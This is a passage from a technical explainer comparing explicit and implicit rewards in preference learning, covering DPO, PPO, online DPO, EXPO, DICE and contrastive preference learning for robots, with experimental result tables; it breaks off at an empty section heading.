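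All three scores are log-ratios, so the improvement came from the training target, not from a separate reward head. Gao and colleagues therefore do not regard the implicit form as the problem, although they cite work by Lin and Razin on its weaknesses. After reinforcement learning with the better step scores, a policy solved 16.3% of its test problems on average, compared with 14.0% for one trained with the DPO reward.

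## Which kind of reward produces the better language model?

Online training against an explicit reward model usually produces a slightly better language model than DPO on a fixed set of pairs. Much of the advantage seems to come from using answers the model generates during training, which an implicit reward can label too. The difference is small enough that many developers accept it in exchange for simpler training.

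### DPO against PPO

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on three tasks, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO controlled the sentiment of the text better than PPO, and it matched or beat PPO in summarisation and in single-turn dialogue, where the model answers one message. Lambert says in *Lecture 6* that other developers took until about the autumn of 2023 to find the data and settings that made DPO work. According to his textbook on RLHF, those settings included surprisingly low learning rates.

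*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared models trained with different algorithms while controlling the data, and both favoured PPO. Lambert, a co-author of the second paper, describes DPO as "a hair behind" in these studies. He adds that data is often far more important than the algorithm, so a developer may gain more from improving the preference pairs than from switching to PPO.

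Xu and colleagues offered two explanations for PPO's lead. Swamy and colleagues report the first, that DPO has a harder optimisation problem with extra local minima, which are solutions that no small change improves although better ones exist elsewhere. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) reports the second, that DPO makes no use of prompts without labelled answers. PPO can train on such prompts because the policy writes its own answers. These explanations concern the optimiser and the data rather than the form of the reward.

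### Online training with the same loss

As described earlier, Swamy and colleagues proved that RLHF and DPO return the same policy when the reward model and the policy can express the same reward functions. Both methods fit the same pairs with the same logistic loss over the same set of functions, so they find the same reward. By DPO's derivation, its policy is already optimal for that reward, so RLHF's reinforcement-learning stage returns the same policy.

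They designed their experiments to approximate these conditions. They trained models from the openly available Pythia family to summarise Reddit posts. The explicit reward model and the policy started from the same supervised checkpoint, trained on the same human preferences, and differed in architecture by a single linear layer. The online runs used the online DPO described earlier, with the same settings as the offline runs. GPT-4o compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the policy won, averaged over three training runs.

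| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO, one pass | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2 | not reported |
| Online DPO, answers from the supervised model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO, answers from the offline DPO model | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Online training did better than offline training, although the theorem predicts a tie. Extra gradient steps can't explain the difference, because one pass of offline DPO takes as many steps as online training from the supervised model. The two-pass run is likewise the right comparison for the last row, and there the smaller model did 7.1 points better with online training.

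Swamy and colleagues then tested several possible causes of the gap between online and offline training. Fresh answers contain no new information about what people prefer, since their labels come from a reward model that learned from the same pairs. A stronger pull towards the reference policy can't fully explain the gap either, because the online and offline runs used the same regulariser, and other researchers still found a gap after adding a KL penalty to DPO. If extra answers make the optimisation easier even when they are redundant, more of them should help, but nearly tripling the training set with new prompts raised the win rate by only about half a point for each model.

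Swamy and colleagues also tested whether the gap arises because explicit reward models make better use of varied data, and concluded that it does not. The human-labelled pairs came from many models, so the researchers built a narrower set from their own supervised model's answers, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. On this set, offline DPO won 56.8% of comparisons, online training from the supervised model won 58.8%, and online training on answers from the DPO model won 65.2%. Online training therefore still helped a lot on top of DPO, even with less varied data.

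With the original pairs, online training from the supervised model beat offline DPO by 6.4 points, but its lead fell to 2 points when the fixed pairs also came from the supervised model. This suggests that most of the original advantage came from training on the model's own answers, and a smaller part from the explicit reward that labelled them. The evidence is indirect because the labeller also changed between the two experiments.

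This is consistent with the point about information. An ideal learner would extract everything from the fixed pairs, but a real policy learns mostly about text like the text it trains on, and its own answers contain the mistakes it makes. The labeller still matters, because when Lin and colleagues ran iterative DPO using each kind of reward to label fresh answers, the explicit reward produced the better policy.

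### Does a simple reward narrow the search?

Swamy and colleagues favour a different explanation, which is that judging an output can be simpler than generating it. Suppose a good summary states the main point briefly and accurately. A reward model can learn to check for this from relatively few preference pairs. The best policy is more complicated, because it has to choose every word of the summary. RLHF learns the simple reward first, and its second stage can return only a policy that is optimal for that reward. DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the training pairs but are not optimal for any simple reward. RLHF would therefore need fewer pairs than DPO to find a good policy.

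Swamy and colleagues prove that fitting a policy directly would give the same result as RLHF if the search covered only policies that are optimal for simple rewards. The only known practical way to impose that restriction is to train a reward model and then optimise against it. The reward model is as large as the policy, so it could in principle learn something just as complicated. Their argument therefore also relies on the common observation that large networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions, and they leave open why this happens.

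To test whether judging summaries is simpler than writing them, they used *best-of-N* sampling, in which the policy writes N summaries and the reward model picks one. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked about as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better. Increasing the size of the policy did improve the results.

Their main evidence comes from two tasks designed to remove the gap between generating and judging. In one, the model had to summarise a post in two words. Offline DPO won 21.9% of comparisons and online DPO 23.2%, a much smaller difference than before. In the other, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human-written summary appear, in order, in the model's summary. The reward model was not given the human-written summary, so to judge perfectly it would have to predict that summary's exact wording, and writing the summary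 would then be easy. Online training did not help on this task, with a score of 0.354 for offline DPO and 0.352 after an online round.

Both results fit the prediction, but they could have other explanations. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full ones, so a fixed data set covers more of what the policy might write, and fresh answers add less. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model had to predict the wording of a target summary it could not see, so its labels may have been too inaccurate to improve any policy.

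Swamy and colleagues say that to fit the training pairs, an implicit reward has to learn something equivalent to a generator. In the Hamiltonian-cycle test of Razin and colleagues, an implicit reward judged new routes almost perfectly although its policy could not write a valid one, which is evidence against this part of the account.

Some of their own measurements also fit poorly with it. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the likelihood of held-out human choices was 0.593 under the explicit reward, 0.526 under DPO's implicit reward, and 0.567 under a third reward that used the policy's log-probability without a reference policy. For the larger model, the figures were 0.610, 0.545 and 0.598. Dropping the reference policy therefore closed about 60% of the gap for the smaller model and 80% for the larger one, although the network was still a generator. Likelihood depends partly on how confident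 the predictions are, and a small $\beta$ keeps DPO's predictions close to 0.5. However, the three rewards also finished in the same order in best-of-N sampling, which depends only on how each reward ranks the responses.

A weaker version of the narrower-search idea remains plausible. Explicit rewards may well be easier to learn from limited data for another reason, such as the sensitivity to particular tokens discussed earlier, and a policy optimised against the better reward would benefit. The cycle test also illustrates why a policy can need more training after it has learned to judge. But repeating the reinforcement-learning stage with the same implicit reward and the same $\beta$ would change nothing, because the DPO policy is already optimal for them. Further improvement has to come from a better reward, a weaker penalty or a departure from the ideal case, such as incomplete training.

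### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

In *likelihood displacement*, the pattern described earlier, DPO makes both answers in a pair less likely. In the worked example from the first section, the preferred answer had a log-probability of $-22$ under the reference policy and the rejected one had $-23$. If training lowers these to $-24$ and $-31$, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the implicit rewards are $-0.2$ and $-0.8$. The gap is 0.6, the predicted preference is $\sigma(0.6) \approx 0.65$, and the loss falls from 0.69 at the start of training to about 0.44.

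The loss was 0.51 in the original example, where the preferred answer became more likely. The new outcome therefore counts as better under DPO's loss, even though the policy is now about 7.4 times less likely than the reference policy to write the preferred answer.

This can seem odd, because the DPO gradient contains a term that raises the preferred answer. The two answers share a network, however, so lowering one can drag down the other. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of their log-probabilities, and let $s$ be the step size, including $\beta$ and the weight on the pair. For a small step,

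$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w|x) \approx s\big(\|g_w\|^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l|x) \approx s\big(\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\|g_l\|^2\big).$$

The gap between the two grows by $s\|g_w-g_l\|^2$, which is never negative, but the preferred answer still becomes less likely whenever $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. For example, if $\|g_w\|^2 = 1$, $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle = 3$ and $\|g_l\|^2 = 11$, the changes are $-2s$ and $-8s$, in the same proportion as in the example above. This is an obvious risk for answers that differ by only a few words, because their gradients overlap so much. Hu and colleagues cite Smaug, a variant that adds a term to the loss to keep log-probabilities high for such pairs.

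It is harmless in itself for one answer to lose probability. The two answers in the example started with a combined probability of less than four in ten billion. But the lost probability may go to a bad answer that no labeller saw. Offline DPO cannot detect this, whereas an online method will eventually sample that answer, and a good reward model will give it a low score.

Lambert shows the effect in a real DPO run with a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model, where the gap between the two rewards widened while the preferred answer's log-probability gradually fell. He says displacement may be one reason online methods do better, but that its practical impact is not well known. Displacement need not always be harmful, because the probability could also move to answers better than either in the pair.

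### Over-optimising either kind of reward

*Over-optimisation* means raising a reward so far that a higher reward no longer indicates a better answer. With an explicit reward model, it takes the form of the reward hacking described earlier. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023) is a well-known study of the problem. A common defence is to combine several reward models, but *Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports that this reduces the exploitation without eliminating it. Swamy and colleagues take the problem's persistence as a sign that neither explicit reward models nor policies generalise very well to unfamiliar answers.

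DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it can overfit its implicit reward. Hu and colleagues point out that when each prompt has only one pair of answers and one label, as in some public data sets, the preference always goes the same way. The best fit is then a predicted probability of 100%, which needs an infinite gap between the rewards. DPO can keep lowering its loss by pushing the probability of the rejected answer towards zero. This is true for any value of $\beta$, so the theoretical optimum no longer depends on the reference policy.

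Training never gets that far, because at $\beta = 0.1$, going from 90% to 99% confidence means changing the ratio of the two answers' probabilities by a factor of $11^{10}$, or about 26 billion. Hu and colleagues note that early stopping and similar limits keep real DPO policies closer to the reference policy than the theory would suggest. An explicit reward model fitted to the same labels also has no finite optimum, but developers can stop training it when its accuracy on held-out pairs peaks, then choose the strength of the KL penalty separately. With DPO, $\beta$ and the length of training have to control both the fit to the labels and the distance from the reference policy.

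*Identity preference optimisation* (IPO), a variant of DPO, addresses this with a squared loss whose target is a difference of $1/(2\beta)$ between the two log-ratios, or 5 at $\beta = 0.1$. The loss penalises the policy for exceeding this target, which should prevent the runaway fit, but the results below show that it does not guarantee a better model.

### Should a model copy the spread of human preferences?

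Hu and colleagues also object to what DPO aims for. Suppose that a prompt has two possible answers, that 75% of people prefer A to B, and that the reference policy already gives A three times the probability of B. They regard this policy as optimal because its probabilities match the division of opinion, so they think tuning should leave it unchanged. But under the Bradley-Terry model, a 75% preference corresponds to a reward gap of $\log 3$, so the DPO optimum multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by $3^{1/\beta}$. A becomes nine times as likely as B when $\beta = 1$, and about 177,000 times as likely when $\beta = 0.1$.

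Hu and colleagues prove a general version of this for a broad family of losses that includes DPO and IPO. Under mild assumptions, if such a loss improves a policy on prompts where the reference policy is poor, it makes the policy worse on prompts where the reference policy is already optimal. They also show that as the penalty weakens, DPO and IPO approach a policy that always gives the single most preferred answer, whereas they want a policy that reproduces the full spread of preferences.

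Their remedy is called *explicit preference optimisation* (EXPO). Despite its name, it has no separate reward model, and "explicit" refers to stating directly what the policy should match. In one version, the policy's own preference for the chosen answer is

$$p_\theta = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)+\pi_\theta(y_l|x)},$$

and training minimises

$$\big(p_\theta-[\lambda\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}+(1-\lambda)]\big)^2,$$

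where $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same quantity for the reference policy. Averaged over many labels, the best value of $p_\theta$ is a mixture of the reference policy's preference and the human one. If both are 75%, the policy stays at 75% whatever $\lambda$ is. If the reference policy chooses A only 40% of the time and $\lambda = 0.2$, the target is $0.2 \times 0.40 + 0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.68$.

The other version of EXPO adds two separate terms. One keeps the policy close to the reference policy, and the other is $\log(1+\pi_\theta(y_l|x)/\pi_\theta(y_w|x))$. This second term is the ordinary logistic loss with the policy's log-probability as the reward. Swamy and colleagues tested the same loss, which doesn't use a reference policy. EXPO is therefore closer to an implicit reward than its original description implies, although it doesn't use the log-ratio between the policy and the reference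 policy.

Hu and colleagues tuned a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and evaluated it on AlpacaEval 2. The table gives percentage win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, before and after correcting for length.

| Method | Win rate | Length-corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 6.33 | 4.04 |
| DPO | 14.62 | 16.71 |
| IPO | 11.16 | 13.31 |
| EXPO, first version | 14.64 | 20.32 |

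EXPO ties with DPO before the correction and leads by 3.6 points after it. This result is promising, but it comes from a single benchmark. On a set of chat prompts, EXPO's answers were somewhat more varied than DPO's, as the theory predicts.

None of this favours an explicit reward model, because RLHF and DPO share the same optimal policy. An ideal RLHF run would also make A 177,000 times as likely as B. Whether that is a fault depends on the question. A model that reflects varied preferences may be useful for matters of taste, but most users want the right answer every time on matters of fact. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should be able to recognise it but should not assert it in half of its answers.

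Hu and colleagues argue that it may be too early to conclude that offline training is worse than online training, since most of the comparisons supporting that conclusion used DPO or similar methods. Their argument is reasonable, but their own table doesn't compare offline methods with any online method.

### Labelling new answers with an implicit reward

If much of the advantage of online training comes from fresh answers, a DPO model should be able to gain some of that advantage without an explicit reward model. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with DICE, a form of iterative DPO. The researchers started from a model already trained with DPO and used its implicit reward to pick the best and worst of 16 new answers to each prompt. In each of the two rounds, the current model became the new reference policy.

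Two additions kept the method from reinforcing its own errors. The implicit reward's chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than its rejected ones, so Chen and colleagues subtracted a penalty for each character from the reward and adjusted it until the average difference was close to zero. They also mixed the new pairs with pairs from the original training data. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and every row after the first includes two rounds of further training.

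| Method | Zephyr, 7 billion parameters | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting DPO model | 12.69 | 18.20 |
| More DPO on the original pairs | 4.96 | 21.04 |
| The model judges its own answers when prompted | 14.14 | 21.80 |
| DICE | 20.71 | 27.55 |

More training on the old pairs improved Llama slightly but made Zephyr much worse, possibly through overfitting. Training on fresh answers improved both models and required no new human labels or separate reward model. In a one-round test on Zephyr with only new pairs, the length penalty raised the win rate from 13.32% to 18.88%, but doubling the penalty lowered it to 14.40%.

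A model can improve by training on its own implicit reward partly because a second round optimises the same reward harder. Write $\pi_0$ for the original reference policy and $\pi_1$ for the DPO model. If the second round were ideal and used the implicit reward of $\pi_1$ without the additions, its optimum would be proportional to $\pi_1^2/\pi_0$, which is the policy the first round would have reached with $\beta$ halved. An answer that became twice as likely relative to another in the first round would become twice as likely again in the second. DICE departs from this ideal case because it trains on labelled pairs rather than on the size of the reward, but the calculation suggests why the gains should eventually stop. Chen and colleagues saw no further improvement after three rounds, and they warn that a poor implicit reward can make the whole process collapse.

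They also compared the implicit reward with explicit ones as a labeller. On 500 pairs of Zephyr's own answers, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time. An explicit model trained on the same data agreed 62.4% of the time, and a second, trained on about nine times as many pairs, agreed 65.6% of the time. Most ranking studies find the opposite. But the test seems to favour the implicit reward, because the pairs came from a data set built partly by using this reward to pick the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 answers, so it was likely to be confident about them. With only 500 pairs, its lead over the second explicit model could also be chance.

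Swamy and colleagues found that the win rate improved when a DPO model wrote several summaries and its implicit reward picked the best. This agrees with DICE, and it means the model had learned something that its ordinary answers did not show. Contrary to DICE, however, an explicit reward model was significantly better at ranking the same summaries. Chen and colleagues did not train a policy with their explicit labeller, so we cannot tell from the higher agreement with GPT-4o which labeller would have produced the better model.

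### What developers use

Published recipes for open models often combine the two kinds of reward. Lambert describes four from the second half of 2025.

| Model | Date | Use of preferences |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 3 | July 2025 | DPO on reasoning traces, after supervised fine-tuning |
| Olmo 3 | November 2025 | DPO on reasoning traces, after supervised fine-tuning |
| LFM2 | November 2025 | DPO adjusted for length, on partly fresh data, followed by RLVR |
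| Nemotron 3 | December 2025 | DPO and a related loss in one offline stage, on data that a generative reward model scored |

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program checks the model's output, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution. RLVR needs neither an explicit nor an implicit model of human preference, but it works only where such a check exists. LFM2 uses DPO first and RLVR last. Nemotron 3 uses both an explicit reward, to evaluate the data, and an implicit one, to train the policy.

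The data for DPO now comes largely from other models. A strong model usually judges the answers, as in UltraFeedback, but developers disagree about which models should write them. Work on Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, found that some answers should come from the model being trained, which fits the evidence for fresh samples. The training of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 was based on a different theory, *delta learning*, which holds that the contrast between the two answers in a pair matters more than where they came from. Lambert reports that both models were trained with preferred answers from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and rejected answers from one with 0.6 billion. Their success shows that DPO can be useful without any fresh answers, but fresh answers might still have improved the result.

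Lambert thinks DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one. In his view, it works particularly well in recipes that draw training data from many teacher models, and may help less in cleaner ones. He believes most large laboratories have enough engineers to run methods with higher peak performance. His judgement about current practice is informed, but the recipes differ in their base models, data and budgets, so we can't tell from their results how much of the higher peak is due to an explicit reward.

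## How can a robot policy carry an implicit reward, and how well does it work in simulation?

A robot policy can carry an implicit reward if people judge what a robot does by how close it comes to the best available behaviour, rather than by the reward it collects along the way. *Contrastive preference learning* (CPL) assumes this. In its original simulated tests, CPL usually produced a better policy than an explicit reward model followed by reinforcement learning. In two later studies on newly built data, the explicit method did better on average.

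### Why DPO does not transfer directly

A language model's answer is complete when someone judges it, but a robot segment usually stops in the middle of a task, so the quality of its actions depends partly on what the robot can still achieve afterwards. In reinforcement learning, the *value* $V^*(s)$ is the total reward that the best policy would collect from state $s$ onwards, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total if the robot takes action $a$ first and then follows the best policy. The *optimal advantage*, $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, measures how far the action falls short of acting optimally.

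Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, use *maximum-entropy* reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus for keeping the policy's actions varied. A constant $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus, much as $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty in DPO. The best policy then satisfies

$$\alpha\log\pi^*(a|s) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s) = A^*(s,a).$$

Suppose that every action has a certain outcome and that later rewards count as much as early ones. $Q^*$ is then the immediate reward plus the value of the next state. Adding up the steps of a segment that runs from $s_0$ to $s_k$ cancels all the values in between:

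$$\sum_{t}\alpha\log\pi^*(a_t|s_t) = \sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_k) - V^*(s_0).$$

In language, two answers to the same prompt share $V^*(s_0)$, which cancels when they are compared, and $V^*(s_k)$ is zero because nothing follows a finished answer. The log-probabilities therefore give the difference between the two rewards, and DPO uses only that difference. Two robot segments generally start and end in different states, so four unknown values remain in the comparison. Estimating them would require much of the machinery that DPO avoids.

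Another difficulty is that a poor robot policy can reach a good state by luck, and a good policy can end up in a bad one, as *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) points out. A language model doesn't face this uncertainty.

### Summed reward and regret

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people prefer the segment with the higher summed reward, and most later work on robots did the same. The alternative is that people prefer the segment with lower *regret*, the total reward lost by not acting optimally.

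Suppose a gripper has to reach a handle and loses one point for every step until it gets there. Two segments begin ten steps from the handle and last two steps each. The gripper moves two steps closer in one segment and two steps away in the other. The values below leave out the bonus for varied actions.

| Segment | Summed reward | Value at start | Value at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the handle | −2 | −10 | −8 | 0 |
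| Away from the handle | −2 | −10 | −12 | 4 |

Neither segment reaches the handle, and both have the same summed reward, so a Bradley-Terry model of summed reward predicts an even split between them. If the model uses negative regret instead, the predicted chance of preferring the first segment is $\sigma(4)$, or about 98%. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), Knox and colleagues use a pair with the same summed rewards, in which one segment has a regret of 4. They suspect most readers would choose the segment with less regret.

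The same group had already tested the two assumptions on human choices in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022). Regret described the choices better, and the change in state value over a segment carried information about preferences that summed reward missed. The group left deep learning to future research, and according to Hejna and colleagues, early regret-based algorithms had run only in simple grid worlds. Regret also seems hard for people to judge, because they need at least a rough idea of the best behaviour to notice that a robot falls short of it.

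The choice between the two assumptions makes no difference to ordinary DPO, because both answers are complete and share a prompt.

### The loss for contrastive preference learning

The negative regret of a segment is the sum of its optimal advantages, and each optimal advantage equals $\alpha\log\pi^*(a|s)$. Under the regret assumption, then, the values at the two ends of a segment are part of what people compare, and nobody has to estimate them separately. Putting a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ gives the CPL loss for a preferred segment $\tau^+$ and a rejected segment $\tau^-$:

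$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPL}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\sum_{\tau^+}\alpha\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)-\sum_{\tau^-}\alpha\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\right)\right].$$

Training raises the probability of the actions in preferred segments relative to those in rejected ones. It doesn't need a reward network, value estimates or new robot behaviour.

One could instead train a separate network to predict the advantage and then extract a policy from it. But a valid optimal advantage has to satisfy $\int e^{A(s,a)/\alpha}\,da = 1$ in every state, which is very hard to impose on a large network with continuous actions. A policy meets this constraint automatically because its probability density integrates to one.

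DPO is the special case of CPL in which every segment lasts one step and both segments start in the same state. The usual form of CPL has no reference policy, so its implicit score is $\alpha\log\pi_\theta$ rather than DPO's log-ratio. Hejna and colleagues also derive a version with the log-ratio, which amounts to DPO over many steps, by assuming that people judge behaviour against the best policy that stays close to the reference.

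CPL recovers the best policy if it has unlimited preferences that follow the regret model and a network able to represent that policy. Hejna and colleagues also prove that with any amount of data, CPL learns the optimal policy for some reward function. This second guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because their proof takes $\alpha\log\pi$ as the reward, and even a bad policy $\pi$ is optimal for the reward defined this way.

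### Keeping the policy near the data

Like the DPO loss, the CPL loss depends only on a difference between two scores, so very different policies can fit the data equally well. Hejna and colleagues give an example with one state and three actions, where the data compare only the first two and each wins half the time. A policy with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has the same loss as one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which usually chooses the action that nobody has evaluated. This is the robot counterpart of likelihood displacement in DPO, and it may be more dangerous, since an unfamiliar action can take the robot into states where it has no useful training.

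They reduce the risk by multiplying the rejected segment's score by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Lowering the probability of both segments by the same factor now increases the loss, because the drop in the preferred segment counts more than the drop in the rejected one.

This example uses the settings from most of their experiments, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. Their policy for these tasks predicts one action per state, and they treat deviations from it as random noise of fixed size, so a recorded action's score is the negative of its squared distance from the predicted action. The table compares two policies by the sum of these squared distances over each segment.

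| Policy | Distance from preferred segment | Distance from rejected segment | Loss, $\lambda = 1$ | Loss, $\lambda = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the data | 32 | 48 | 0.18 | 1.17 |
| Far from the data | 64 | 80 | 0.18 | 2.49 |

The plain loss is the same for both policies, although one has moved much further from anything in the recordings. With $\lambda = 0.5$, training favours the policy that stays closer to them. Hejna and colleagues also started most runs with behaviour cloning on the same segments, which helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

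### The MetaWorld experiments

The main tests used MetaWorld, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Hejna and colleagues chose six: picking an object from a bin, pressing a button, opening a door, opening a drawer, sliding a plate and sweeping an object into a hole. For each task they partly trained a policy, aiming for about 50% success, and recorded 2,500 episodes with random noise added to the actions. But the success rates in the recordings ranged from 15.6% for the button to 60.1% for the drawer. They then cut segments of 64 steps from the episodes.

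The preference labels came from an expert policy, not from people. The researchers trained this policy to 100% success, used its value estimates to calculate each segment's regret, and labelled the segment with less regret in each pair as preferred. They built a *dense* data set with 2,500 segments and a label for every possible pair, or about 3.1 million comparisons. They also built a *sparse* data set with 20,000 segments but only 10,000 comparisons, so each segment appeared once. Each data set had one version that gave the policy the exact positions of the arm and objects (the state) and another that gave it camera images of 64 by 64 pixels.

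The explicit baseline was *preference-based implicit Q-learning* (P-IQL). It trains a reward network on the preferences, then applies implicit Q-learning, an offline reinforcement-learning algorithm that estimates values without evaluating actions missing from the data. The reward is explicit, since "implicit" refers only to how the algorithm estimates values. A supervised baseline imitated all the segments and then only the preferred ones. For the state data, the researchers also ran PPO on an explicit reward with a KL penalty, as in RLHF for language models.

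The table gives the success rates in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, in per cent, with the average over the six tasks in the last column.

| Data | Method | Bin | Button | Door | Drawer | Plate | Sweep | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State, dense | Supervised | 66.9 | 21.6 | 63.3 | 62.6 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 51.3 |
| | PPO | 83.7 | 22.7 | 79.3 | 66.7 | 51.5 | 55.3 | 59.9 |
| | P-IQL | 70.6 | 16.2 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 49.6 | 60.6 | 56.2 |
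| | CPL | 80.0 | 24.5 | 80.0 | 83.6 | 61.1 | 70.4 | 66.6 |
| State, sparse | Supervised | 67.0 | 21.4 | 63.6 | 63.5 | 41.9 | 50.9 | 51.4 |
| | PPO | 68.0 | 24.5 | 82.8 | 63.2 | 60.7 | 58.2 | 59.6 |
| | P-IQL | 75.0 | 19.5 | 79.0 | 76.2 | 55.5 | 73.4 | 63.1 |
| | CPL | 83.2 | 29.8 | 77.9 | 79.1 | 56.4 | 81.2 | 67.9 |
| Images, dense | Supervised | 74.7 | 20.8 | 62.9 | 64.5 | 44.5 | 52.5 | 53.3 |
| | P-IQL | 83.7 | 22.1 | 68.0 | 76.0 | 51.2 | 67.7 | 61.5 |
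| | CPL | 80.0 | 27.5 | 73.6 | 80.3 | 57.3 | 68.3 | 64.5 |
| Images, sparse | Supervised | 71.5 | 22.3 | 65.2 | 67.5 | 41.3 | 55.8 | 53.9 |
| | P-IQL | 80.0 | 27.2 | 74.8 | 80.3 | 54.8 | 72.5 | 64.9 |
| | CPL | 78.5 | 31.3 | 70.2 | 79.5 | 61.0 | 72.0 | 65.4 |

With state data and dense comparisons, CPL beat P-IQL on all six tasks, by an average of 10 points. Its lead fell to 5 points with sparse comparisons, and the two methods were nearly equal with images and sparse comparisons. Each figure comes from only three or four training runs, and the reported spread is often several points, so the smaller differences are weak evidence that either method is better.

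P-IQL gained more than CPL from the switch to images. Hejna and colleagues suspect that P-IQL's value estimates improved because they randomly shifted the images, a standard way to get more varied training examples from limited data. Such shifts have no equivalent for state data, which gives exact positions. If this explanation is right, part of CPL's lead on state data comes from P-IQL's poor value estimates.

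CPL also did better than behaviour cloning trained on only the best 5% or 10% of the recordings, which the researchers selected with the true reward, so it had learned more than how to copy the best examples. This baseline averaged 48% to 49% on the state data.

PPO collected 3.84 million additional steps from the simulator, so in total it used 25 times as much data as CPL in the dense setting and four times as much in the sparse setting. It beat CPL on only three of the twelve state comparisons. This is weak evidence about online training, because PPO was very sensitive to the strength of the KL penalty, and the researchers had to limit both its rewards and the randomness of its actions to make it work well.

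With images, CPL completed 200,000 training steps on one GPU in 10.2 hours, while P-IQL took 16.5 hours. CPL also trained fewer parameters (2.1 million versus 9.6 million), because P-IQL also needs a reward network, a Q-function and a value function. According to *Preference-based Policy Optimization from Sparse-reward Offline Dataset*, doing without value estimates may also help when rewards are rare, because a value function can become too optimistic about situations with little data. That work uses contrastive preference learning to avoid this problem.

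Hejna and colleagues also kept 5,000 segments fixed and increased the number of comparisons per segment from 2 to 16. CPL improved on every task except sliding the plate, while P-IQL changed less and sometimes became worse. The reward network seems to have been the cause. On the door task, its training loss rose from near zero with two comparisons per segment to about 0.16 with sixteen, so it no longer fitted its own data. The researchers had tuned every method on 10,000 comparisons and kept those settings afterwards. They consider this a drawback of P-IQL, which has more parts to tune, but a retuned P-IQL might have closed some of the gap on dense data.

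### Do the computed labels favour CPL?

The labels in these experiments follow the regret model, which CPL assumes. P-IQL normally assumes summed reward, so the comparison might seem unfair.

Hejna and colleagues reply that regret labels should help P-IQL too. A reward network trained on these labels learns an approximation of the optimal advantage, and they prove that using the exact optimal advantage as a reward gives the same best policy as the true reward. This reward is also convenient because the action with the highest advantage in a state is already the best one, so the algorithm does not need to look further ahead.

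The reply is sound if the reward network makes no errors, but a real network makes errors at every step, and reinforcement learning adds them up over an episode. The proof doesn't show how much these errors reduce P-IQL's performance, and the paper has no matching MetaWorld run with labels based on summed reward. The paper's own labels were also hard to produce, because several ways of calculating the advantage that should agree in theory disagreed in practice. The researchers used the one that agreed best with the others.

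### Results with human preferences

Human preferences are a better check, since nobody designed them to fit either model. Hejna and colleagues used existing human preferences for two simulated walking robots, Walker and Hopper, from the offline benchmark D4RL. The "medium-expert" data sets, which mix mediocre and expert behaviour, had 100 preferences each. The "medium-replay" sets, which contain behaviour from a policy's earlier training, had 500 each.

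A second explicit baseline was the *Preference Transformer*. Its reward model is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, so the reward for a step can depend on what happened before it. The method then trains the policy with implicit Q-learning. Higher scores in the table are better.

| Method | Walker, medium-expert | Walker, medium-replay | Hopper, medium-expert | Hopper, medium-replay |
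|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-IQL | 99.9 | 71.6 | 88.6 | 60.2 |
| Preference Transformer | 110.2 | 76.6 | 86.7 | 78.9 |
| CPL | 109.2 | 48.3 | 109.1 | 72.4 |

CPL won clearly on Hopper's medium-expert data but lost clearly on Walker's medium-replay data, where it scored 48.3 and the Preference Transformer scored 76.6. On the other two data sets, it scored close to the Preference Transformer and above P-IQL. Hejna and colleagues suggest that CPL lost on the Walker data because a single person labelled it by following rules set in advance, which may not match regret. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

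CPL was not purely implicit in this experiment either. Because they had so few preferences, the researchers first trained a separate model to predict which of two segments a person would prefer, then used its predictions to label many more pairs for CPL. They stress that this model isn't a reward function, because it takes whole segments as input and doesn't score individual steps. But it is still a separate network that learns human preferences and provides labels for training the policy, much like the explicit labellers in online DPO.

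### Two related methods from 2023

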